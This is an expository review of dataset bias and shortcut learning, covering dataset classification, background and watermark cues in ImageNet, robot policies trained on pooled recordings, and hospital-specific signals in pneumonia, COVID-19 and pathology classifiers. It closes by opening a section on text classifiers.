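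Content therefore differs enough to identify the source of well over half the pictures, and at least some networks also use original resolution. Nobody yet knows how much of the 84.7% accuracy each accounts for. The two overlap, since product shots and logos on the web are probably small more often than landscapes are. A useful test would be to train on pictures chosen so that all three collections have the same distribution of original sizes. If accuracy stayed near 84%, resolution would not be needed to reach it. If accuracy fell to near the captions' 64%, resolution would probably account for much of the gap, though matching by size would also remove some of the difference in content.

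The cues that identify a collection may also depend on the kind of image. For chest X-rays, which all show the same part of the body, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes dataset classification mainly to brightness and texture rather than anatomy.

### Separable collections and object classifiers

An object classifier trained on one collection doesn't necessarily use the cues that a network uses to tell collections apart. Tommasi and colleagues warned that dataset classification gives no insight into how a model of one object class will transfer. For example, their dataset classifier hardly ever confused the toys in ETH80 with the photographs in MSRCORID. The two collections were equally separable for cars and cows, yet the classifier trained on toy cars did well on MSRCORID's real cars, while the one trained on toy cows failed on real cows.

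Two datasets can be easy to tell apart without causing a comparably large loss of accuracy, as ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 show. A classifier can tell their images apart with 81.8% accuracy, which gives an estimate of 1.27 for Ben-David and colleagues' divergence d. Their bound would then allow an object classifier's error rate to rise by 64 percentage points between the datasets, even before adding λ. Accuracy actually fell by only 11 to 14 points.

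A classifier trained on one collection can also fail on another when the two collections' images are impossible to tell apart. If two teams draw random photographs from the same supply but only one counts vans as cars, a dataset classifier will score at chance because it is given only the pictures, not their labels. A car classifier trained on one team's labels can still get vans wrong when tested on the other's.

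Separability has some value as a rough guide. DataComp and LAION are hard to tell apart, and they were nearly interchangeable as training data in Liu and He's comparison of losses. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that classifiers trained to separate old data from new tend to help determine whether a shift is harmful, though the paper treats that as a separate question from whether a shift has occurred.

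The harm from a difference between collections depends partly on whether it is related to the labels within the training collection. If every picture in a collection has gone through the same compression, the traces identify the collection perfectly but don't reveal which pictures contain a car, so a car classifier gains nothing by learning them. When different classes come from different sources, however, such traces can reveal the class. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) studied detectors of AI-generated pictures trained on a collection in which the real photographs were JPEG files and the generated pictures were uncompressed, so compression traces alone could separate the two classes. One detector recognised 80.5% of uncompressed real photographs as real. It recognised 94.8% of the same photographs after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression.

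In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the link between class and JPEG settings in ImageNet. They assigned each class one of 22 settings and recompressed a chosen share of its training pictures with that setting, using random settings for the rest. When all the settings were random, the network's features contained almost no information about compression. As the share rose, the features contained more information about compression, and the network's object predictions depended more on it. With a strong link, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule as the training set. In the original ImageNet, the link is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a network trained on those pictures still encoded more about compression than one trained with random settings.

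## Testing whether a classifier uses the quirks of its collection

When Stojnić and colleagues gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG settings, the network's object predictions came to depend on compression. People often conflate three claims about such quirks: that a quirk is present in a collection, that it predicts the label in the training data, and that a classifier trained there uses it. Each claim needs its own evidence. A network that can identify which collection a picture came from, like the one Liu and He trained, is evidence only for the first.

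A feature that every picture in a collection shares can't help a classifier tell the classes apart. Caltech101's standard width is the same for motorbikes and cannons, but height could vary with the object's shape, so it might differ between classes. Caltech-256's makers worried about image size, which a classifier can likewise use in place of the object only if it varies with the class.

A quirk shared by all the classes in a dataset can still make a classifier fail on other data. For example, a classifier trained only on bright pictures may fail on dark ones even if it never used brightness to separate the classes.

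### When two sources are pooled

A mark that identifies a picture's source can predict the label when researchers combine collections, even if it is useless for this within one collection. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of pictures from sources A and B, and the object appears in 80% of A's pictures and 20% of B's. A classifier that labels every picture from A positive and every picture from B negative is right 80% of the time without using the object at all. A test set split off at random has the same mix, so the classifier scores 80% there too.

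Now take a new source in which half the pictures are positive. If a share *a* of them look like A's, and this has nothing to do with the object, the rule's accuracy is

0.5*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) = 0.5

which is chance, whatever the value of *a*.

Whether such a rule is worth learning depends on how hard the object is to recognise. Suppose a classifier can also judge the object directly, but is right for only 75% of the pictures in each class. The odds that its judgement is right are three to one, compared with four to one for a guess based on the source. When the two disagree, the source is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule for the pooled data ignores the object. If the direct judgement were right 90% of the time, its odds would be nine to one and the best rule would follow the object. Evaluators can expose the source rule by scoring A and B separately, with equal numbers of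 positives and negatives in each, because the rule then gets only 50% on both.

### Classifying blank patches

One way to look for quirks that predict the label is to train a classifier on only a small part of each picture. In *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, Model and Shamir (2015) took a 20-by-20-pixel square from each picture in nine collections, too small for a person to recognise the object. They trained a classifier on 2,885 numerical descriptions of the squares, covering properties such as texture, edges and brightness. The table gives its accuracy in percent for six of the collections.

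| Collection | Chance | Square from the centre | Square from a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | 1 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| NEC Animals | 1.7 | 33.7 | 31.5 |
| MSRCORID | 5 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Caltech101 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| PASCAL | 5.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Model and Shamir treat any score above chance as a sign of bias, because a person could not name the object from the square. This reasoning is unconvincing for COIL-100, where each class is a single object photographed from many angles. A square from a red cup would be red in nearly every picture, so its colour is a fair clue to which of the hundred objects it shows.

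The best evidence comes from NEC Animals, whose pictures have a standard backdrop. Squares from the bottom right corner show neither the object nor any scenery, and they look alike to a person, but the classifier still labeled 33.7% of them correctly. Model and Shamir suggest that photographers took all the pictures of each object in one session. Slight changes between sessions in the lighting or the temperature of the camera's sensor would then distinguish the classes. They recommend photographing the classes in random order, or taking the training and test pictures in separate sessions.

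They also checked whether the squares held any general clue to the object. On each of four collections, they trained classifiers to tell whether a square came from a picture of a car or an animal. Chance accuracy was 50%. The classifiers scored between 63% and 73% on squares from the same collection, but between 48% and 52% on squares from the other three. A general clue, such as the texture of fur, should have worked across collections. Each run tested only 4 to 12 squares per class, so the tests could have missed a weak general clue, but most of what the classifiers had learned was evidently specific to one collection.

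In a thesis supervised by Shamir, *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) repeated the corner test with a neural network, VGG16, and added a test that shuffles the pixels of each picture. The collections include Imagenette, with ten classes from ImageNet, and "Caltech 20", with twenty classes from Caltech-256. The figures are again percentages.

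| Collection | Chance | Whole picture | Corner square | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 59 | 17 | 10 |
| Natural Images | 14.3 | 85 | 27.6 | 40.5 |
| Caltech 20 | 5 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| COIL-20 | 5 | 100 | 27.8 | 20 |

Erukude attributes the scores above chance to bias, but shuffling pixels leaves a picture's colours intact, so a classifier could still use the blue that is common in pictures of aeroplanes. When Erukude shuffled 16-pixel tiles instead, accuracy on Imagenette rose from 10% to 28.4%, presumably because tiles preserve pieces of the objects. The chance figures are also correct only if the classes are equal in size. Caltech-256's classes range from 80 pictures to 827, so always guessing the largest of the twenty classes would probably score above 5%.

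A corner of an ordinary photograph may contain both context, such as sky or grass, and artefacts of the photography. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, tried to separate the two by altering whole pictures. One alteration was a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into coarse and fine detail. When networks were trained on the transformed pictures, accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on Imagenette, did not fall on COIL-20, and rose from 70% to 80% on a set of faces from Yale. They propose that steady or rising accuracy indicates artefacts of the photography.

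This is weak evidence for a general test. Accuracy on COIL-20 was already 100%, and the Yale test set has only 90 pictures according to the thesis, so the rise in accuracy there is a difference of nine faces. Erukude and colleagues acknowledge that a collection can pass their test and still be biased.

All these experiments train a new classifier on squares or altered pictures, but a network trained on whole pictures can also use the object and might not use the corner. To find out what such a network uses, researchers have to test it on altered pictures without retraining it.

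### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They cut the object out of each test picture and pasted it onto the background of another picture, from either the same class or a randomly chosen one. In another version, they covered the object with strips of its own background. The table gives the accuracy in percent of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures from the nine classes.

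| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The second row is a control for the effects of pasting, which leaves rough edges and odd combinations. Pasting alone lowers the ImageNet network's accuracy by 13.9 points. The further drop of 6.0 points from the second row to the third comes from the background no longer matching the class. Without the control, the mismatch would seem to cause the full 19.9-point drop. For the other network, the mismatch lowers accuracy by 14.3 points. The two networks score almost the same on the original pictures, so ordinary test accuracy doesn't show that one depends on backgrounds more than twice as much as the other.

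Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the effect of a mismatched background by only 2.3 points, and using up to 16 times as many training pictures did not noticeably change it.

Two of their other figures need more caution. They report that a network trained on the original nine-class pictures needs the background for about 35% of images, meaning it gets them right in their original form but wrong on a random background. This count has no same-class control, so it includes pictures that the network got wrong because of the pasting. They also found that 87.5% of objects could be misclassified when placed on the worst background for each one, but a worst-case search gives little evidence of how often such backgrounds occur.

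Covering the object doesn't remove all information about it. A network trained only on cut-out objects on a black background scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, where chance is 11%. Xiao and colleagues think it used the size of the covered area, which reveals the size of the object.

They then trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than a network trained on the original pictures, but it lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures. When shown backgrounds alone, it scored only about 15%. The reliance on backgrounds therefore came largely from the link between background and class in the training pictures, and breaking that link removed most of the reliance.

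### Adding a watermark

One quirk of ImageNet is tied to a single class, cartons. Many of the training pictures of cartons have Chinese writing across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person there, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of validation pictures overall. They built a test set, ImageNet-W, by laying a transparent watermark of different Chinese characters, meaning "shortcut", over every validation picture.

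| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Change with watermark, all classes | Change with watermark, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP, original large version | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, trained on two billion LAION pictures | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 |

The last column is the better evidence that ResNet-50 relies on the watermark. A watermark hides part of the picture, which could lower the accuracy of any network, even one that had never seen a watermarked carton. Images wrongly labelled "carton" probably account for only part of the 26.7-point drop, because the average probability that ResNet-50 assigns to "carton" rises from 0.07% to just 7.6%. But hiding part of a carton should not make it easier to recognise. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rises from 48% to 88%, most plausibly because it had learned to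 treat the watermark as a sign of a carton.

The evidence for CLIP is weaker because each class has only 50 validation pictures, so a rise of 12 points corresponds to six pictures of cartons. Li and colleagues did find watermarked cartons in LAION, so the link between watermarks and cartons also exists outside ImageNet, and a classifier trained on the web could learn it. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that Chinese watermarks also affect many other ImageNet classes in popular networks. Dropping the features most sensitive to watermarks reduced the effect without much loss of accuracy.

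This quirk probably lowers ResNet-50's score on ImageNet, because the test pictures of cartons lack the watermark that the network learned to associate with cartons. Comparing scores on two collections would not reveal the quirk if neither collection had watermarks in its test pictures.

A network can also use several quirks at once, and Li and colleagues found that methods for reducing reliance on one often increased reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) gives a controlled example in which the task is to classify birds pasted onto land or water scenes. In the training pictures, the background matched the kind of bird 95% of the time, and the presence of a watermark matched it 90% of the time. A ResNet-50 scored 98.9% on new pictures with the same match rates, but 66.5% on the group where it did worst. Training it to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on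 pictures in which only the watermark was misleading. Training it to ignore the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures in which only the background was misleading. A classifier that passes a background test after such training may therefore have become worse in a way the test can't detect.

### When the background is evidence

A classifier's use of the background is not necessarily a fault. Boats are usually on water, so a classifier that ignored the surroundings would discard information. People use surroundings too, especially when an object is blurred, as Xiao and colleagues point out.

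How useful the information is depends on where the classifier will be used. Suppose a blurred shape puts the odds of a boat at two to one. If water appears in 90% of pictures with a boat and 10% of those without, seeing water multiplies the odds by nine, to eighteen to one. But every picture from a harbour camera contains water, so there the water is not evidence of a boat, and the odds should stay at two to one. A classifier that still multiplied by nine would report too many boats. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) makes the same point about cows, which are often in pastures but also walk through Indian cities.

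Testing a background cue on another collection shows whether it is general. The backgrounds that Zhang and colleagues tested on the 2005 PASCAL data were much less useful in pictures from new sources, so the cue was in large part specific to the original sources rather than to the places where such objects are found. Random backgrounds are a harsher test, which matters for a classifier that must handle unusual scenes but much less for one that will only see objects in their usual settings, such as fish in water.

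The objection is weak for the watermark and the blank corners of NEC Animals. A factory's name could help a classifier find cartons in similar advertisements, but nobody would want it to identify a carton wherever there is Chinese writing. The state of a camera's sensor on the day someone photographed an animal doesn't help classify images from anywhere else.

### Robots trained on pooled recordings

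The pooled-source problem also affects robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images, and usually an instruction in words, into movements. Several recent policies were trained on Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million recordings of robots at work from many separately collected datasets. Each dataset tends to have its own scenes, camera positions and small range of tasks, so the scene and camera angle can reveal which task is likely.

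*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on this pool by instructing them, in a simulator, to put a spoon on a towel. One of the sub-datasets contains this task, but all three policies consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

Xing and colleagues express the problem as the information that two factors share, such as camera view and task, divided by their average entropy. Entropy measures variety in bits: it is 0 for a single option and 2 for four equally likely ones. For two sub-datasets of equal size that have no views or tasks in common, and in which view and task are unrelated within each, the result is

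4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the sum of four entropies, those of the views and the tasks in each sub-dataset. With one view and one task in each, *C* is 0 and the result is 1, so the view gives the task away. With four of each, *C* is 8 and the result is 1/3. Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within sub-datasets weakens the shortcut. But the shared information is one bit in both cases, because the view still reveals which sub-dataset's tasks are possible. Variety only makes that bit a smaller part of what the policy has to work out.

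They also give an upper limit for sub-datasets that overlap. As printed, this limit falls to zero when both sub-datasets contain all the same views and tasks, even if the proportions differ, which can't be right. If a task and a view each make up 80% of one sub-dataset and 20% of the other, they occur together in 34% of the pool, compared with 25% if they were unrelated.

The experiments are more persuasive than the formulas. Xing and colleagues used a real robot arm and recorded one object from one camera position and a second object from another position. They fine-tuned the policy π0 on both sets, then tested it with the pairings reversed. The shortcut score is a human rating of how far the robot carried out the task associated with the camera position instead of the task in the instruction.

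| Training recordings | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from its own position | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus computer-generated views from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object adds recordings as well as a link between the two positions, so the extra recordings alone could account for some of the improvement. The last row makes it less likely that they account for all of it, since that row adds no new objects or movements.

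More varied training data can make a policy generalize worse. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera views from two to ten by giving each task its own view. Because each view then identified a single task, the success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller policy, fell to zero on new pairings of task and view.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find out which cues the policies trained on the full pool rely on. The Coke can example suggests that something in the scene outweighed the instruction, but that could have been the table, the camera angle or the robot's own arm. Changing these one at a time while keeping the instruction fixed would narrow down the cause.

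## Classifiers moved between hospitals

Some hospitals treat sicker patients than others, so the source of a medical image is often linked to its label for a real reason. A network that recognises the hospital from an X-ray therefore has useful information about the patient, but that information stops being reliable when the network is used at a different hospital. Medical imaging is the best-studied case in which source shift affects practical use. Hospitals also record each patient's age, department and scanner, while web photographs usually lack comparable records.

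### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

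The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC). An AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike the AP for guessing, the AUC for guessing doesn't depend on how common the disease is. Scores in bold are from tests on the same source or sources as the training data.

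| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.750** | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | **0.802** | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | **0.931** |

The Mount Sinai network transfers worse than the NIH network by headline drop but better by transfer gap. It loses 0.085 when tested on NIH's X-rays, while the NIH network loses 0.055 when tested on Mount Sinai's. But the Mount Sinai network is only 0.033 behind the native network on NIH's X-rays, while the NIH network is 0.107 behind on Mount Sinai's. Mount Sinai's training set had roughly 10,000 X-rays with pneumonia and NIH's had fewer than 1,000, so part of the 0.107 may come from training on more positive examples rather than on local ones.

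Neither of these two networks did significantly worse in Indiana than on its own hospital's X-rays. But Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807. The test could easily have missed a drop as large as the other two.

### Ranking patients by hospital

The network trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The difference comes from pairs of X-rays from different hospitals, which make up about three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled test. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the network must have ranked about 98% of these pairs correctly. In nearly all of the cross-hospital pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without it is from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly.

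Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one. Its AUC is 0.861, which is the average of the share of X-rays with pneumonia that came from Mount Sinai (about 92%) and the share of those without it that came from NIH (about 80%).

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of NIH's X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the left or right side of the body were a strong clue. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens would not hide the source.

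To test whether pneumonia networks exploit this, they drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. The second column below can be calculated from the rates.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital identity alone | Network's AUC, both hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
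|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicts the disease in the training data, the better the network does on new patients from the same two hospitals, but it doesn't improve on patients from Indiana. The imbalance may also lower performance in Indiana. All four unbalanced training sets gave a lower score there than the balanced one, although the confidence intervals overlap. Comparing two finished collections can't isolate the effect of disease rates in this way.

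### What else differs between hospitals

The experiment shows that networks can exploit a difference in disease rates, but it doesn't explain the drops in the first table, because Mount Sinai differs from the other two in several ways.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH and Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Average age 63; mostly inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department | Average ages 47 and 50; all outpatients in Indiana, probably many at NIH |
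| Equipment | Mostly portable scanners | Scanner types not reported |
| Disease rate | 34.2% | 1.2% and 1.0% |
| Reporting practice | Positive if the radiologist's report mentions pneumonia as a possibility | Stricter labelling |

These differences also affect one another. Sicker patients and looser labels both raise the recorded disease rate, and unstable patients need portable scanners. Cohen and colleagues attributed such drops to labels rather than images, so they would emphasise the last row, but these data can't separate its effect from those of the other rows.

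Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai was taken on an inpatient ward or in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). With the help of hospital records, the researchers found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. A network trained and tested only at Mount Sinai could have used these differences to predict pneumonia without anyone noticing.

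A classifier can also perform worse on other patients from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from one institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set that had supplied its training data and 0.67 on the other.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

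Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so an X-ray's source was enough to determine its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data assembled this way to see what they would learn. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites with the NIH collection, which has no COVID-19 cases. In the second, the positives and negatives both came from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, but from separate collections and different periods.

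On new pictures from their own dataset, the networks had AUCs of 0.99 or higher. On the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The two native scores are almost equal, so nearly all of the drop counts as transfer gap. But a native network can also use signs of a picture's source, so its 0.99 doesn't show how well a network could do from the lungs alone.

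The drop might also have come from different labelling rules. Journals tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, while the Spanish collection labelled X-rays as positive if the patient had a positive laboratory test, even though some of these patients' lungs may have looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish X-rays as positive only where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. Using simpler networks didn't reduce the drop either.

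They looked for the cues in three ways:

- **Attribution maps.** These score each pixel by how much it moves the network's output away from its output for typical COVID-free pictures. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted side markers, arrows, the corners of the picture or the diaphragm.
- **Generated images.** A pair of networks learned to convert COVID-free X-rays into ones that looked positive, and back again. They made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the converted pictures their new label.
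- **Editing by hand.** DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative one, and fell from 99.99% to 98.8% for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

The edits are the best evidence that a particular cue matters, because a converted picture differs from the original in many ways and we can't tell which difference changed the classifier's answer. But the published swap covers only one pair of X-rays, and in that pair the marker was not enough to overturn the positive diagnosis.

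An external test can miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positives and negatives in both of theirs, so even the scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may partly reflect positioning. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it directly.

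The two lead researchers told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that each hospital should supply both positive and negative cases. Careful collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each designed to detect one kind of cue. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other cues, such as side markers or positioning.

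### Brain scans and tissue slides

According to Saleknia and Sabokrou, Wachinger and colleagues trained a classifier that identified which dataset a brain MRI scan came from with 71.5% accuracy. Adjusting the scans to remove differences between sites made the datasets harder to tell apart while preserving biological variation, so at least some of the differences between datasets were technical. Wachinger and colleagues have also used dataset classification to look for bias across 15 large public collections of brain scans.

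Pathology slides leave more room for technical differences, because laboratories must preserve, slice, stain and scan the tissue. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied six cancers in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with slides from many hospitals. Within each cancer, a network identified the submitting hospital with an AUC between 0.964 and 0.998. A network given patients' clinical details instead of slides averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of how well the first network identified hospitals. Standardising the slides' colours lowered the first network's AUC, but the average stayed above 0.85.

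Tests of whether a network can identify a slide's source in TCGA need to keep the cancers separate. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so recognising the cancer narrows down the site. In *Biased data, biased AI*, which covers more than 140 institutions, features from a network trained on everyday objects identified the source of 70% of slides, while features from a network trained to classify TCGA's cancers identified 86%. The link between cancer and site may partly explain this difference.

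Howard and colleagues then measured how much the signature inflates other scores. They trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, and tested them with two ways of splitting the slides. The usual split can put slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, while a stricter split keeps all of a hospital's slides in a single set. With the usual split, the networks could predict 56 of the characteristics. With the stricter split, scores fell for 51 of these, and 20 were no longer detectable. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to chance.

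The comparison uses the same slides and labels throughout, so a harder collection or a different labelling rule can't explain the loss. However, Howard and colleagues note that the stricter method would also discard a true biological association that existed at only one hospital.

The University of Chicago's slides illustrate how a network can use the hospital to predict a patient's ancestry. It was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Networks that had trained on its slides, as in the usual evaluation, mistook its patients of European ancestry for patients of African ancestry more often than networks that had not. Only three of its patients had European ancestry, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

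### Foundation models and the medical centre

Many medical classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from many images, usually without labels. A hospital can then train a small classifier on those features. If the features encode which medical centre an image came from, every classifier trained on them can rely on that information.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology models on TCGA slides from five centres and five cancers. With features from one of them, Phikon-v2, a linear classifier named the centre correctly for 99.3% of images and the cancer for 83.0%. They also looked at each image's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the images with the most similar features, and divided the number with the same cancer by the number from the same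 centre. The ratio was above 1 only for Virchow2, at 1.2.

The centre also influenced diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues classified each image by the most common cancer among its neighbours, the images with the most similar features, and examined the neighbours that led to wrong answers. If the centre didn't matter, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This links the errors to the centre, but doesn't show how many would disappear if the features contained no information about it.

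A neighbour with the same cancer from the same centre counts on both sides of that ratio, although it can't show whether the shared cancer or the shared centre matters. PathoROB, a later benchmark from Kömen and colleagues, excludes such neighbours and scores models from 0 to 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models tested with PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that standardising stains and correcting the features together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

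Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, replaced the counts with distances. For each image, let *a* be the average distance to the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from other centres, and *b* the average distance to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same centre. The margin is

(*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *a*)

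If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, the margin is −0.2, and the image is closer to images from the same centre than to images with the same diagnosis.

On a collection of tumour and normal tissue images, a nearest-neighbour classifier using features from each of 20 pathology models identified the diagnosis with 93% to 99% accuracy and the medical centre with 91% to 100%. The models' median margins ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 were positive. Even for Virchow2, which tied for the highest median, 12.9% of images had a margin of zero or less. Features from DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs, also identified the centre with 91% accuracy, so a model's features can reveal the centre without any training in pathology.

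Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on data in which the centre predicted the diagnosis more and more strongly. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three benchmarks. The correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, on centres absent from the training data. In a similar test on prostate biopsies from two centres, four models that process whole slides lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their advantage over guessing. The harm therefore depends on the data used to train the final classifier as well as on the foundation model. Centre labels combine differences in staining, scanners and other factors, as Grisi and colleagues acknowledge, so these results don't show which is responsible.

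Features from radiology models also contain information about an image's source. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a linear classifier using features of chest X-rays identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7% accuracy and the institution from 37 with 46.6%. Always choosing the most common option would give 31.9% and 20.3%. Removing this information does not reliably improve performance at new hospitals. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), training a network to hide the site made the site harder to recover from its features, but improved pneumonia detection at a new hospital only under some shifts.

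### Models that kept their accuracy

Some predictions remain accurate at new sites. Howard and colleagues cite models trained on TCGA that detect two genetic features of colon cancer, microsatellite instability and mutations in the BRAF gene, and that stayed accurate on patients from other collections. Both features were also still detectable when they trained and tested on different hospitals. Microsatellite instability has well-established effects on how tissue looks, which gives a network a biological signal to learn.

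A high score on a second group of patients is less convincing when nobody has checked which cues the classifier uses. The pneumonia classifier in *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* had an AUC of 0.995, and 0.984 on a second cohort. The drop is very small, but a cue such as patients' positioning could have been present in both groups.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports a more controlled test, which varied the staining and scanning of soft-tissue tumour slides. Of the seven models, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were the most robust to these changes, especially after training that included a few slides with varied stains. In Grisi and colleagues' tests, Virchow's features identified the centre with 94% accuracy, and TITAN lost 18.9% of its advantage over guessing when the centre predicted the diagnosis. A model's features can therefore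 identify the centre even if the model is robust to a new stain or scanner. A new hospital is a harder test when its patients, disease rates and reporting practices also differ.

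## Cross-dataset tests on text

Text classifiers also lose accuracy when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another. The possible explanations are the same as for images, but some of the checks are easier with text. Researchers can remove a whole sentence from the input, or change only the kind of writing and keep the same annotators and instructions.

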